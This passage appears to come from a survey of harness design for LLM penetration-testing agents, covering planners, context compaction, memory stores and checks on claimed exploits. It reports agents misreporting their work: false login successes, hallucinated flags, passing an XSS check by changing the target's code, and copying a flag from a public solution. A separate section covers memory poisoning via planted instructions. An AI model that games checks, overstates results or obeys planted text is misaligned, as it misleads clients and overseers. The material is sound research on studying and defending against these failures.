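PentestGPT v2 failed on one of the 13 machines, PlayerTwo, which used a custom game protocol with no public documentation. The agent identified the service, but its attempts to test it failed, which lowered the past-success signal. The model also couldn't predict how many steps an unfamiliar protocol would require, so the path looked long. The harness dropped the path, as its rules required, even though that path led to the solution.

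The four signals can't distinguish a hopeless path from one that requires a new idea, because both produce repeated failures and weak evidence. Deng and colleagues saw something similar in a live Hack The Box competition, where the system solved 10 of 13 new machines and ran out of paths to try on the other three. A human tester might spend a day studying an unknown protocol because its presence is suspicious, but PentestGPT v2 has no signal for that kind of interest.

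### Pairing a model with a classical planner

Difficulty estimates help an agent choose among the paths it has thought of, but they don't ensure that it has considered every available path. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents CHECKMATE, which uses a classical planner to identify the available paths. A classical planner is an ordinary program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal.

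A classical planner works with explicit facts and with actions that have preconditions and effects, as the tools in PentestGPT v2 do. In the puzzle, holding the brass key is a precondition for opening the blue box. The planner would therefore list this action as available after turn 4 but not in turn 3, without relying on the model to recall the box.

Traditional planners need to know every effect in advance, which is impossible in a penetration test because nobody knows what a scan will find until it runs. CHECKMATE lets an action have an unknown effect and fills it in afterward. Its loop has four steps:

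1. The planner compares the known facts with the preconditions of its actions. If it can see a complete route to the goal, it uses that route. Otherwise it lists the actions that are possible now.
2. A language model picks the most promising action from the list.
3. An LLM agent carries it out, using a prewritten outline of the command. The planner supplies details such as the target's address.
4. The harness turns the result into new facts. Fixed rules handle output with a predictable structure, and a language model handles the rest.

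The loop ends when the agent reaches the goal or the planner runs out of actions. The planner keeps track of the whole plan, and the model interprets messy output.

A classical planner will in principle find a valid sequence of actions if one exists, but only among actions that somebody has defined with accurate preconditions and effects. If the model misreads a scan and records the wrong software version, the planner's logic will still be valid, but its plan will rest on a false fact. On an undocumented protocol like PlayerTwo's, the planner would probably have no suitable action to propose.

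#### The comparison with Claude Code

Wang, Shi and colleagues compared CHECKMATE with Claude Code, using the same model for both. To measure cost and reliability, they chose 20 tasks that both systems could solve and ran each task three times.

| Measure | CHECKMATE | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 100% | 75% |
| Variation in cost between runs | 0.129 | 0.451 |
| Variation in time between runs | 0.093 | 0.325 |

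The variation figures are coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). CHECKMATE cost an average of $0.68 and took 7.75 minutes per task, which was 53% cheaper and 54% faster than Claude Code.

Requiring three successes in a row makes a modest difference in reliability look larger. If every run had the same independent chance of success, a 91% chance per run would produce a 75% rate for all three (0.91³ ≈ 0.75). A 9% chance of failure is still a real disadvantage for a client who pays for one test. Both systems could solve all 20 tasks, so the comparison shows how consistently and cheaply they did so, and leaves out tasks that only one of them could solve.

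One case shows where the savings came from. On an old version of a messaging program, CHECKMATE took 3 steps and Claude Code took 26. Claude Code's first scan failed because it lacked administrator rights. Instead of rerunning the command with those rights, it wrote its own scanning scripts. It then scanned several small ranges of ports before reaching the one it needed. Later, it spent a long time configuring one tool, then abruptly switched to another. Wang, Shi and colleagues also saw it vary basic procedures between sessions, scanning every port in one and only common ports in another.

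A further experiment tested two simpler ways of helping Claude Code on 20 tasks, again with three runs each. One was a searchable library describing more than 14,000 security modules and scripts, and the other was a structured plan file that Claude Code updated after every command. Both made Claude Code more efficient, but CHECKMATE was still cheaper and faster. Writing a plan down evidently helps less than having a program work out which actions the plan allows.

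Some of CHECKMATE's advantage may come from its prewritten commands rather than its planner. Claude Code had to construct its own commands from the library's tool descriptions. The experiment did not isolate the planner's effect, which would have required giving Claude Code the same prewritten commands without the planner. The targets were also single vulnerable applications with little or no network behind them, so they were a poor test of long attacks, where an external planner should be most useful.

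### Whether stronger models still need an explicit plan

This machinery may make up for the weaknesses of older models, and a stronger model may plan well enough inside a plain loop. Deng and colleagues' results partly support this. The five existing systems they tested solved between 27% and 39% of the XBOW challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5. All five improved with the better model, but their designs mattered less, and a different system came first.

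Peng and colleagues' comparison of 13 purpose-built systems and two coding agents also favours simple designs. Three single-agent systems with a plain ReAct loop finished in the top six of the purpose-built systems. Having a tree or graph was no guarantee of a good result:

| System | How it plans | Score out of 130 |
|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Parallel ReAct loops that start from different suggestions | 88 |
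| LuaN1ao | Graph | 83 |
| Kimi CLI | General coding agent with a short prompt | 72 |
| Claude Code | General coding agent with a short prompt | 69 |
| VulnBot | Graph | 27 |
| PentestGPT | Tree | 18 |

The two graph systems score 56 points apart, so implementation quality evidently matters more than the type of plan. These systems differ in too many other ways for the scores to show what a graph adds. The challenges are also short, and planning helps little when an agent needs only three steps.

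A capable coding agent also adds some planning and monitoring to the plain loop. Claude Code normally keeps a to-do list, which is a simple linear plan, and it can notice when a command has stalled and stop it. Even a strong model evidently needed a good loop. When Wang, Shi and colleagues kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model but replaced Claude Code with another agent program, OpenInterpreter, the agent confirmed no exploitable weaknesses on any target and sometimes waited for a person to tell it what to do next.

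More reasoning by the model helps, but it hasn't made planning in the harness redundant. In tests by Deng and colleagues, extended reasoning raised every system's score on the XBOW challenges, usually by 6 to 10 percentage points. With Claude Opus 4.5 and extended reasoning, PentestGPT v2 solved 91%, while the best older system solved about 60%. Better tools and memory account for part of that gap. In a more controlled comparison, adding the planner to a version of PentestGPT v2 that already had the tools let it take over one more of GOAD's five machines.

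*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), a study outside security, used the formal rules of classical planning to check 1,800 attempts by four models. Success varied more between models than between the six prompting strategies or three agent designs tested, which supports the advice to get a better model before redesigning the loop. The study also found little evidence that the prompts or agent designs gave the models planning competence, so a loop that prompts the model to plan may not produce a good plan.

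*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tested whether models can choose their own type of plan for web, software and simulated physical tasks. The best type varied with the task and the model. For every combination of model and benchmark, letting the model choose did worse than using the best fixed type. If that holds in penetration testing, a developer should compare several types of plan on the intended targets instead of leaving the choice to the model.

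For short web challenges, a good coding agent with a to-do list is a sensible default, and a more elaborate plan is worth adding only if it improves results. An explicit plan is easier to justify on networks, where the agent has to return to old paths after new discoveries, but the evidence for this is limited. The planner helped the agent take over one additional machine on GOAD, and the tests included no models from the second half of 2026. A current model might have taken over that machine without the planner.

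An explicit plan could be worth keeping because the client of a penetration test should learn what the agent examined as well as what it found. If an agent scans every port in one session and only the common ones in the next, the client can't infer much from a report that lists no weaknesses. A plan that the harness maintains can show which paths the agent tried, which it dropped and which it never reached.

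## Memory over long runs

If an agent makes 150 tool calls and each returns 3,000 tokens, the results alone come to 450,000 tokens. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to send the whole history every time. The model processes the first result 150 times, the second 149 times, and so on, for a total of 3,000 × (150 × 151) / 2, or about 34 million tokens.

If an agent resends its full history with every model call, the total number of input tokens grows with the square of the number of calls. PentestGPT v2 made a median of 234 model calls on the GOAD network. If each call added 3,000 tokens to the history, a run of that length would use about 82 million input tokens.

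If the harness replaced the history with a 10,000-token summary whenever the history reached 100,000 tokens, the 150-call run would process about 8 million tokens instead of 34 million. The summary would have to contain everything the agent still needs.

### Why a larger window does not settle the matter

A model with a million-token window could take in all 450,000 tokens, but it might not use them well. Deng and colleagues tested this with 50 tasks from a GOAD deployment. Each had one clearly correct response, such as finding a particular account's password in earlier output and trying to log in with it. The researchers padded the context with real scan results and session histories until it was 10% to 90% full.

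Accuracy started to fall once the context was more than 40% full, dropping from 94% to 78% at 60% full and to 61% at 80% full. Above 40%, the model failed to use relevant information from earlier in the context in 42% of failures, invented tool output in 31%, and ran a plausible but incorrect command in the remaining 27%.

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old, so the decline may be smaller or start later in current models. It is also unclear how the percentages apply to larger windows, because a 40% load was about 51,000 tokens for GPT-4o and 400,000 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A larger window postpones the problem if accuracy depends on the share of the window in use. If accuracy depends on the number of tokens instead, a larger window mostly lets the model continue to lengths where it is less accurate. The combined figures can't show which explanation is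 right.

Deng and colleagues expect larger context windows to make some memory techniques unnecessary, such as condensing text only to make it fit. They think agents will still need a record outside the context, because a long attack depends on facts that the model may overlook even when the context contains them.

### Where an agent can keep a fact

Harnesses store information in several places, and most use more than one:

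| Form of memory | Content | When the model sees it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working context | Instructions, recent tool calls and their results, word for word | At every call | It fills up, and the model overlooks older parts |
| Compaction | A summary that replaces older history | At every call after the summary | The summary drops or distorts a fact, and the original is gone from the context |
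| Notes | Findings that the model chooses to write down | When the model opens them, or at every call if the harness adds them | The model never writes the note, or never reads it |
| State store | Facts in fixed fields, such as machine, account and time found | When the harness looks up facts about the current target | An outdated entry looks as reliable as a current one |
| Memory attached to a plan | Results stored with the task that produced them | When the agent works on that task or a nearby one | A fact from one branch doesn't reach another |
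| Memory kept across runs | Lessons, successful procedures and preferences | When a new session starts or a search finds a match | The agent applies it to the wrong target, or it contains hostile text |

The model can only use what is in its working context, so the other forms of memory help only if the harness or the model retrieves the right fact when it is needed. Many harnesses are much better at storing facts than at retrieving them.

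### Compaction

Compaction replaces older parts of a run's history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. Usually the harness pauses the agent, has a language model summarise the history, and resumes with the summary and the last few exchanges. Claude Code and Codex both do this, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026). *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in long runs, with agent systems triggering it well before the context window is full because models get worse before that point.

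Penetration-testing systems vary widely in when they compact and what they keep. Peng and colleagues describe these:

| System | When it shortens the history | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT v2 | Gradually from 40% of the window, aggressively above 70% | Findings and the parts most relevant to the current path |
| CyberStrikeAI | At 90% of its token limit | A summary that includes details of weaknesses |
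| SickHackShark | At 50,000 tokens, and more severely at 100,000 | Key notes and unfinished items, then little beyond task assignments |
| H-Pentest | At 6,400 tokens | A summary of key information |
| CHYing | When it simplifies the context | The latest 10 messages |

H-Pentest's limit would allow only two results from the 150-call example. Peng and colleagues found that H-Pentest compacted clues before the agent could follow them up, and they consider this an important reason for its rapid decline on harder challenges. An unusual error message that looks unimportant at call 20 may turn out to be important by call 60. CHYing discarded early findings regardless of their importance and often repeated earlier actions.

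A late trigger can be harmless on short tasks. CyberStrikeAI never reached its limit in these tests, so its summariser never ran. CTFSOLVER, which had the highest score of the purpose-built systems, has no compaction. It divides the work into small tasks with a low round limit, which usually keeps each history short. This works less well when one task depends on a detail from another.

The quality of the summary also affects how well the agent performs. EnIGMA did slightly worse with an overly simple summariser, and *CompactionRL* (2026) reports that changing only the model that writes the summary made a large difference to task success. Even when the agent's own model is strong, developers can't assume that a cheap model will summarise well.

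The agent also can't detect an error in a summary from the compacted context alone, because the text that would contradict it is no longer there (*Beyond Compaction*, 2026). The next summary then builds on the error. *RECAP* (2026) describes how one compaction can affect many later actions and compactions, which makes it hard to trace a failed run to the summary that caused it. Saving the full history on disk at least lets the harness or a person check the summaries against it.

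### One fact in two summaries

Suppose an agent is testing a practice network with a web server, WEB1, and a file server, FILES2. At call 41 it reads a settings file on WEB1 that lists the password for an account on FILES2 called "backup". At call 44 the agent successfully logs in to FILES2 with that password. The harness compacts the history at call 70.

| | Good summary | Bad summary |
|---|---|---|
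| Entry after call 70 | The "backup" account belongs to FILES2. Its password came from a settings file on WEB1 (call 41) and worked on FILES2 (call 44). Not tried elsewhere. | Found backup credentials on WEB1. Next step: log in to WEB1 as "backup". |
| What the agent does | It returns to FILES2 when it needs a file there | It tries the account on WEB1, and the login fails |
| Entry after the next compaction | The same, with the time of the latest login | The backup credentials do not work. |

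The first sentence of the bad summary is correct that the agent found the credentials on WEB1, but it omits which machine the account belongs to, so the summariser guesses. By the second compaction, the summary wrongly describes a working password as useless. The agent may stop using it, and the client's report may omit a real weakness.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, studied how often summaries contain guesses of this kind. They collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 included a request for decisions or next steps. The summaries therefore mixed facts from the environment with plans the summariser had made up, without labelling which was which for the agent.

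The same study then analysed 667 summaries that OpenClaw's summariser wrote during tasks in simulated everyday apps. Another model judged whether each entry had a source in the tool output or the previous summary. It found no source for 3.4% of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, and 67.7% of open to-do items. These figures are upper bounds, because the judge tended to reject entries that did have a source.

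In 29 of the 35 failed runs that Min and Chen analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific to-do item in a summary. Tool output did not support 22 of those 29 items and contradicted another 3. Often the summary had changed the meaning of the task. In one run, a user wanted to send a friend only the film titles the friend had asked for. The to-do item in the summary was to send the list, so the agent sent every title it had found.

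On a separate set of 168 tasks, success was 84.1% with the full history, 76.8% with summaries, and 53.2% with only the most recent history. Keeping only recent history hardly changed success on easy tasks, but on roughly the hardest third, success fell from 69.8% to 18.5%. A developer who tests a memory design only on short challenges could easily miss this drop.

The full history here peaked at an average of about 12,500 tokens, which a current model can read without much trouble. In a long penetration test with 450,000 tokens of history, using all of it would be more expensive and perhaps less accurate, so its advantage over a good summary could shrink or reverse.

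Min and Chen address this by removing every entry without a source before the agent sees the summary. This increased the share of tasks solved in all three runs by 2.1% to 8.9%, depending on the model and the benchmark. However, the filter can't restore facts missing from the summary. In the example, it might remove the false plan to log in to WEB1, but the summary still wouldn't mention FILES2.

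Deleting every unsupported idea could also be too strict for a penetration test, where an untested hunch is sometimes the best lead. Labeling hunches as such may work better. PentestGPT v2 does something similar with an attack tree that separates observations, hypotheses and completed actions.

### Notes that nobody reads

Notes avoid some of the risk of compaction because the model can record a fact as soon as it finds it, while the original output is still in context. The harness only needs a tool for writing notes and another for reading them, but it is difficult to get the model to use the reading tool.

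Tinyctfer has tools for writing and reading notes. Peng and colleagues found that its model wrote notes frequently but read them in only two runs. In one, it read them in the final round to summarise what it had done. In the other, the notes misled it into repeating the same unsuccessful type of attack. CHYing's developers wrote a tool for saving successful findings but never connected it to any of the agents.

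Automatic note-taking can also miss information. In Cruiser, a separate agent checks for important information every sixth round and saves what it finds to a shared file. A password that appears in round 7 may no longer be in the message the agent examines in round 12. Checking after every tool result would require more model calls but wouldn't depend on when the information appears.

SickHackShark's more effective design adds the saved notes to the context at every model call, so the model doesn't have to retrieve them. On a challenge that required several weaknesses in sequence, the notes preserved an early finding that the agent needed later. The model still has to write useful notes, and they take up context space at every call. If they grow to 5,000 tokens, the model will process up to 750,000 tokens of notes over a 150-call run, so the harness eventually needs a way to select which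 notes to include.

This evidence comes from reading the logs of systems that differ in many respects. It shows how notes fail but doesn't measure how much they help. Still, automatically adding the relevant notes to the context looks like a safer default than relying on the model to retrieve them.

### State stores and memory attached to a plan

A state store is a structured record of discovered facts, kept outside the context window. Each fact has a fixed place, so the harness can look it up with an ordinary program. For the "backup" account, the store can have one field for the machine where the agent found the password and another for the machine where the account is valid. Separate fields make it much harder to confuse the two machines, as the bad summary did.

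Deng and colleagues built a store of this type into PentestGPT v2. The store records hosts, services, credentials, sessions and vulnerabilities, each with a timestamp and a link to the step where it was found. Before a model call, the harness builds a context from the current path, the known facts about the target and short summaries of other paths. When the agent works on FILES2, it should receive the "backup" account even if it found the password 150 calls earlier on another machine.

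The summary of an abandoned path includes the findings, status, estimated difficulty and recommended next action. This lets the agent resume the path later without rereading everything it did there. Like the to-do items in Min and Chen's study, the recommended action may be a guess that later looks like an instruction.

To measure the effect of this memory system, Deng and colleagues added it to a version of PentestGPT v2 that already had the tools and the planner:

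| Benchmark | Without the memory system | With it |
|---|---|---|
| XBOW challenges solved | 77% | 85% |
| PentestGPT benchmark machines taken over | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| GOAD machines taken over | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The gain on GOAD is the most relevant to long runs, though it is only one machine. Deng and colleagues say the agent needed to keep its credentials to reach that machine. The gain on the XBOW challenges is harder to attribute to less forgetting, because the agent typically needs only 12 model calls there. A tidier context may help even on a short task. The experiment tested the store, the selection of facts and the summaries together, so it's unclear which of them mattered.

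Incalmo did worse without its structured network record, which is some evidence that the store itself helps. Even a good store has limits. PentestGPT v2 identified a way to take over GOAD's fifth machine but failed to carry it out, which Deng and colleagues attribute to a lack of tokens.

A state store can hold only the facts its designer planned for. For example, it may have no field for an administrator's message that a server will shut down on Friday, though a free-text note attached to the server's entry would preserve it. The program that fills the store can also put a fact in the wrong field, and the mistake is easy to trust because it appears in a neat table.

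Some systems attach memory to the plan. TermiAgent stores memories in a tree and retrieves only those on the path from the current task to the root, which leaves out details from unrelated paths. Peng and colleagues found that LuaN1ao's graph of findings helped on challenges that required combining several discoveries. Trees are poorly suited to sharing facts between branches, so a state store that covers the whole network can do that while the plan keeps the details of each path.

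### Memory from earlier runs

A harness can also keep information after a run ends. The agent can then resume the same test the next morning, or reuse something it learned from one target on another.

To resume a test, an agent needs the state of the specific network it was testing. Deng and colleagues note that human testers connect findings from separate sessions over several weeks, which PentestGPT v2 doesn't do. Saving its store to disk would preserve the facts, but the agent would also need to keep track of its open leads and account for what might have changed between sessions.

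When the target is different, the useful part of a past run is the method. AutoAttacker saves subtasks that succeeded and looks for the most similar one when it faces a new task. VulnBot and xOffense also search past successes, though xOffense does so mainly after a failure. RefPentester also keeps records of failures to avoid repeating them. These systems typically match tasks by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.

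A memory search may match two login pages that have similar descriptions but run different software, and a method that worked on one could waste time or lock accounts on the other. Penetration testing adds a privacy problem, because one client's passwords, machine names and weaknesses should never appear in another client's test. The harness therefore needs a separate store for each client and should share only general lessons between clients.

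### Outside knowledge bases

Agents can also use knowledge that people wrote down before the run, such as tool manuals, descriptions of known weaknesses and testing procedures. The harness searches this knowledge base for passages that match the current situation and adds them to the context. Most of the evidence suggests that adding more knowledge does not help.

Peng and colleagues ran six systems with and without their knowledge bases. Removing the base clearly raised the scores of three of them, and a fourth, H-Pentest, also did better without it. XBow-Comp showed the largest benefit from having one. The scores below are out of 130:

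| System | With the knowledge base | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cruiser | 42 | 57 |
| LuaN1ao | 83 | 90 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 | 61 |
| XBow-Comp | 77 | 71 |

Peng and colleagues conclude from the logs that the main problem was a mismatch between the retrieved text and the target. A passage about a similar-looking weakness can lead the agent to pursue the wrong approach, and the agent may give the passage more weight than its own observations because it looks like expert advice.

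Most of these differences are small. LuaN1ao's gain of 7 points could come from one more success on a hard challenge and one more on an easy one. XBow-Comp's loss of 6 points could also be chance. Cruiser's gain of 15 points is more convincing. The results are a good reason not to expect much from a general knowledge base, but they don't show that one usually does harm.

A knowledge base did help when it contained high-quality, tested exploit records for specific, publicly known flaws. In the runs that involved such a flaw, about 57% of attempts matched the target to the correct entry in the public catalogue but couldn't produce a working exploit. A general description adds little in these cases because the model has already identified the flaw. A record tested against the same software version supplies the missing exploit. The knowledge base needs regular updates, since new flaws appear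 constantly.

Deng and colleagues excluded published solutions to practice machines from PentestGPT v2's knowledge base because its contents also affect what a benchmark score means.

### Facts that go out of date

In a review published in an MDPI journal and reported on by Markovic, researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, examined 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 and found memory problems throughout the field. Agents in these studies often lose track of machines, identities, credentials, sessions, routes and permissions when an attack moves from one stage to the next. They can do well at each stage and still fail overall. In PentestEval, a benchmark the review cites, the whole sequence succeeded only 31% of the time.

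As well as forgetting information, agents in the review used information that was no longer true or that they had filed under the wrong machine or account. The review attributes most failures in moving between machines to an outdated picture of the network, with credentials or routes that no longer matched. Better storage alone won't fix this, because a fact can become outdated while it is stored.

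Facts about a network go out of date at different rates. A server's operating system will probably be the same tomorrow, but a login session may expire in minutes. A route through another machine disappears if the agent loses access to that machine. The agent can also make a fact outdated itself, for example by restarting a service or changing a setting.

Recording where a fact came from and when it expires, as the review recommends for credentials, helps the harness handle these differences. In the earlier example, the entry for the "backup" account would show that the password came from WEB1 and last worked on FILES2 at call 44. It would also include the expiry time, if the agent can find it. A timestamp alone is less useful because the agent can't judge from it how long the fact is likely to last.

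Expired facts are worth keeping. If the "backup" password stops working, the old entry shows that it worked earlier, so somebody may have changed it during the test. The harness can mark the entry as unconfirmed and have the agent check it again before relying on it. The agent should rarely run checks that could lock an account, and it shouldn't repeat them every time a summary omits the result.

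Recording where a fact came from also helps when two observations conflict. Suppose a scan at call 10 found a port open and another at call 90 found it closed. If the scans ran from different machines, a firewall might be treating them differently, and both results could be correct. A store that keeps only the latest value would lose that clue.

Recording where a fact came from doesn't prove that it is true. Defenders sometimes set up honeypots, decoy systems that look vulnerable to attract intruders. Deng and colleagues warn that a convincing decoy could put false information into PentestGPT v2's memory. The memory store would record the source correctly, but the agent would still treat the information as true.

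### Hostile text in lasting memory

Prompt injection becomes more serious if the harness saves the planted text to lasting memory, which researchers call memory poisoning. An instruction held only in the working context disappears when the session ends, but a saved one can affect later sessions that never touch the page it came from. The agent may also mistake the saved instruction for its own earlier finding or a user preference.

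*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) tested whether outside documents could poison two agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. The attacker had no access to the agent or its memory and could only publish a document. A user then gave the document to the agent and asked an unrelated question about it. In a later session, the user requested an ordinary office task, and the researchers checked whether the agent also leaked private information.

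| Average result | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saved the hostile instruction to memory | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| Agent acted on it in a later session | 81.7% | 55.5% |

The agents still answered at least 80% of the original questions correctly, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. In many settings, adding warnings to the prompt reduced how often the agents saved the instruction, but the warnings offered little protection once the instruction was in memory.

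The rates varied a lot between models. The experiments used three DeepSeek and Qwen models, even when testing Claude Code, so they don't show how Claude Code behaves with Anthropic's own models. The tasks were office work in a simulated workspace. A penetration-testing agent might be more suspicious of what it reads, but it also reads far more text from people who may want to mislead it. In the review, Markovic also mentions a study in which web content planted instructions in an agent's long-term memory, and those instructions carried over to later sessions and other websites.

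The safest option is to have no lasting memory, which has little downside for a test that takes one session. For longer tests, a harness can limit what it saves to fields such as port numbers, which can't hold an instruction the way a free-text summary can. It also makes sense to keep text from the target out of any memory that holds the operator's instructions, and to have a person approve general lessons before the harness uses them for another client.

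If the operator discovers that a page was hostile, the harness can also use records of origin to find and delete every entry that came from it, along with the summaries based on those entries. Without these records, the operator must either trust the whole memory or erase weeks of work.

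## Checking whether an action worked

After each action, the harness has to check whether it worked before adding the result to the agent's memory. In a simple harness, the model that chose the action also does this check, and it is often wrong.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested AI agents and ten human professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, tried default passwords on a web server, received status 200 (the code for a successful request), and so wrongly reported that it had logged in. The server had sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which loaded normally and returned the 200.

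A model's statement that it succeeded is weak evidence because the model bases it on output it may have misread. Asking the model whether it is sure adds no information about the target. A false positive here is a reported success that didn't happen, and a false negative is a real success that the check rejects. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) argues in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that false positives persist even when models can run commands to confirm their findings.

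*ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents were right when they said an exploit had worked, using test applications with a published list of real weaknesses. A simple ReAct agent was right 19% of the time, and a more elaborate system that explored several hypotheses was right 42% of the time.

One false success can cause errors in many later steps. Suppose the harness records the password from ARTEMIS's failed login as working. The planner then chooses tasks that need the login, and they all fail. The agent may conclude that its tools are broken, or try the password on other machines and lock an account. Compaction can then keep the false record but drop the server's reply.

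False successes can also outnumber real ones because most attempts in a penetration test fail. If an agent makes 200 attempts and 4 work, a check that wrongly confirms 5% of the failures adds about 10 false successes. About 70% of the confirmed results are then false, even if the check confirms all 4 real successes.

### Plausible, reproducible and confirmed results

Output is plausible if it resembles what a success would produce, as status 200 did for ARTEMIS. An effect is reproducible if it happens again when somebody repeats the action. Repeating an action can expose a glitch or a result the model made up, but it doesn't expose some misreadings because the same misleading output comes back. Another wrong password on that server would probably have produced the same status 200.

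Confirming a result independently requires evidence that the agent could not have invented or guessed. For example, the tester could put a random string on a page that only logged-in users can open, and store a copy in a separate program. If the agent submits the same string to that program, it almost certainly gained access to the page.

An action can have a real effect without exposing a weakness. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with a proof of concept (a working demonstration of the attack). Manual review still found many false positives. In one case, an agent treated a user's access to another user's data as a vulnerability, but the application's rules gave both users access to it. Replaying the demonstration can't reveal this kind of error, because the checker needs to know what the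 application is supposed to allow.

### Flag hallucination

Peng and colleagues call it flag hallucination when a system mistakes other text for the real flag. Eight of the 13 purpose-built systems they tested did this at least once. Their breakdown lists six of these, which reported false flags in 28 combinations of system and challenge, nine of them involving CHYing. The other two appear to be CTFSOLVER and XBow-Comp, which reported false flags after the researchers replaced DeepSeek-v3.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 in the first and GPT-5.2 in the second.

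Stronger models therefore didn't eliminate the problem. Both cases come from a single challenge, so they can't show whether stronger models make it rarer.

The home page of that challenge contained a string that decodes to a joke about unskilled hackers, enclosed in curly brackets. In several systems, the model mistook it for a flag because of its appearance and submitted it. Most of the false flags came from this kind of mistake.

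The harness caused other errors. In a system called sub-agent, a text-matching rule found the placeholder "flag{...}" in the model's own output and ended the run, although the model hadn't presented it as the answer. CHYing's monitoring code automatically submitted a similar placeholder. A developer can avoid these errors by accepting flags only through a dedicated tool call.

SickHackShark successfully combined two weaknesses and tested them with a string it had written in the format of a flag. When the server displayed the string, the model mistook it for the real flag. A harness that kept a list of strings the agent had sent could have caught the error.

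Even when a wrong flag is the model's fault, the harness determines how much the agent loses. The agent loses only one step if the harness checks the flag against the correct answer and lets the run continue after a mismatch, but it loses the whole challenge if the harness ends the run without checking the flag.

### What each check can get wrong

| Check | How it can confirm a false success | How it can reject a real one |
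|---|---|---|
| Exact match with a flag | The agent copied the flag from a published solution | The attack worked, but the agent submitted the wrong string |
| Harmless marker planted by the tester | The agent reached the marker through a different weakness | The weakness has no effect that the marker can show |
| Replay in a clean copy | The copy has a weakness that the real system lacks | The attack depends on data or a service missing from the copy |
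| Second model as judge | The judge believes the same misleading output | The judge doesn't recognise unusual evidence |
| Human review | The reviewer trusts a well-written report | The reviewer can't get a real demonstration to run |

An exact match shows whether a flag is correct but not how the agent got it. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traced 1,056 flags that six models recovered from four sets of CTF challenges. An executed attack supported 72.9% of them, and human reviewers confirmed that the model had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning. The other 16.2% had neither kind of support, mostly because the agent found the flag exposed. In one Cybench run, the agent couldn't reach the target, so it found the organisers' public solution and took the flag from it.

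ULYSSES plants random values in the target, for example as the contents of a file, and a separate program on another host checks what the agent submits. For attacks that should make the target open a connection, network rules prevent the agent from making that connection itself. *AEGIS* (2026) has the agent create a file at an agreed place on the target, then checks for the file through a separate management tool.

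Oke and colleagues describe the precision of their check (the share of confirmed successes that are real) as 100% by construction, meaning that it follows from their definition of success rather than from measurement. The marker can't show which weakness the agent used, so they also inspect the request when they want to confirm a particular one. Their check doesn't cover weaknesses that have no observable effect on the server, including cross-site scripting (XSS).

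#### Replay and the danger of a partial check

Lyu, Shieh and colleagues (2026), in *RECEIPT*, built a replay check for XSS. The agent explores one copy of an application and submits a demonstration, which the checker runs in a fresh copy. One part of the demonstration acts as the attacker and the other as the victim, and the check succeeds only if the attacker's script runs in the victim's browser. The researchers added the parts of this check one at a time on 27 applications:

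| Check | Reports | Real | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent judges its own work | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| A script must run in the browser | 111 | 10 | 9% |
| The check also starts from a fresh copy | 67 | 13 | 19% |
| The demonstration may use only web requests and ordinary browser actions | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| The attacker and victim must also have the right accounts | 14 | 14 | 100% |

Precision fell sharply when the check only required a script to run, because the agent found ways to pass it without a real attack. The agent changed the application's code or data, inserted scripts directly into the browser, or used administrator rights that a real attacker wouldn't have. A partial check can therefore be worse than no check if the agent can influence what the check measures.

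The full check confirmed 30 findings on 50 current applications, and manual review showed that all 30 were real. When the same agent judged its own work, it reported 27 findings, of which only 10 were real. It had often seen its test text in the server's reply and assumed the browser would run it.

The full system missed many real weaknesses, confirming the known XSS flaw in 36% of 45 targets. Lyu and colleagues blame the misses on the agent's search rather than the check. But the check's strict rules may account for some of them, because the agent sometimes found a plausible flaw and couldn't build a demonstration that the check would accept.

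*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents introduce vulnerabilities, reran 100 automatically confirmed attacks by hand on fresh deployments and found no false positives. With a random sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%.

#### Model judges and human reviewers

A second model to check claimed successes is easier to add than a replay system. The reviewer in *Automation-Exploit* (2026) compares each claim with the logs and error messages. In *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), GPT 5.4 Mini misclassified about one of 50 findings that security researchers had already sorted. But it was matching findings to a list of known weaknesses, which a tester wouldn't have for a client's system.

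*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) tested model judges on the harder task of deciding from the evidence alone whether a finding was real. One judge confirmed 97% of real findings, but forged evidence fooled it 29% of the time. Another was never fooled but confirmed only 61% of real findings. A majority vote of six judges confirmed 55% and was fooled 6% of the time. The judges were small open models, so these rates may not apply to the strongest current models. The pipeline's own rules determined which findings counted as real, which makes those labels less certain.

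ARTEMIS has a separate triage module that checks whether findings are relevant and reproducible. Even so, only 55% of its submissions were valid in one configuration and 82% in another. Eight of the ten human professionals submitted no invalid findings. A reproducibility check could easily miss the failed login, because the same misleading reply would come back each time.

Human reviewers can understand context that automated checks miss, such as which users are meant to share data, but their time is limited. The Hacker News' *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting* (2026), an article promoting a commercial testing product, reports that Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports to its open-source reward programme in October 2026 after a surge of automated submissions, most of them invalid.

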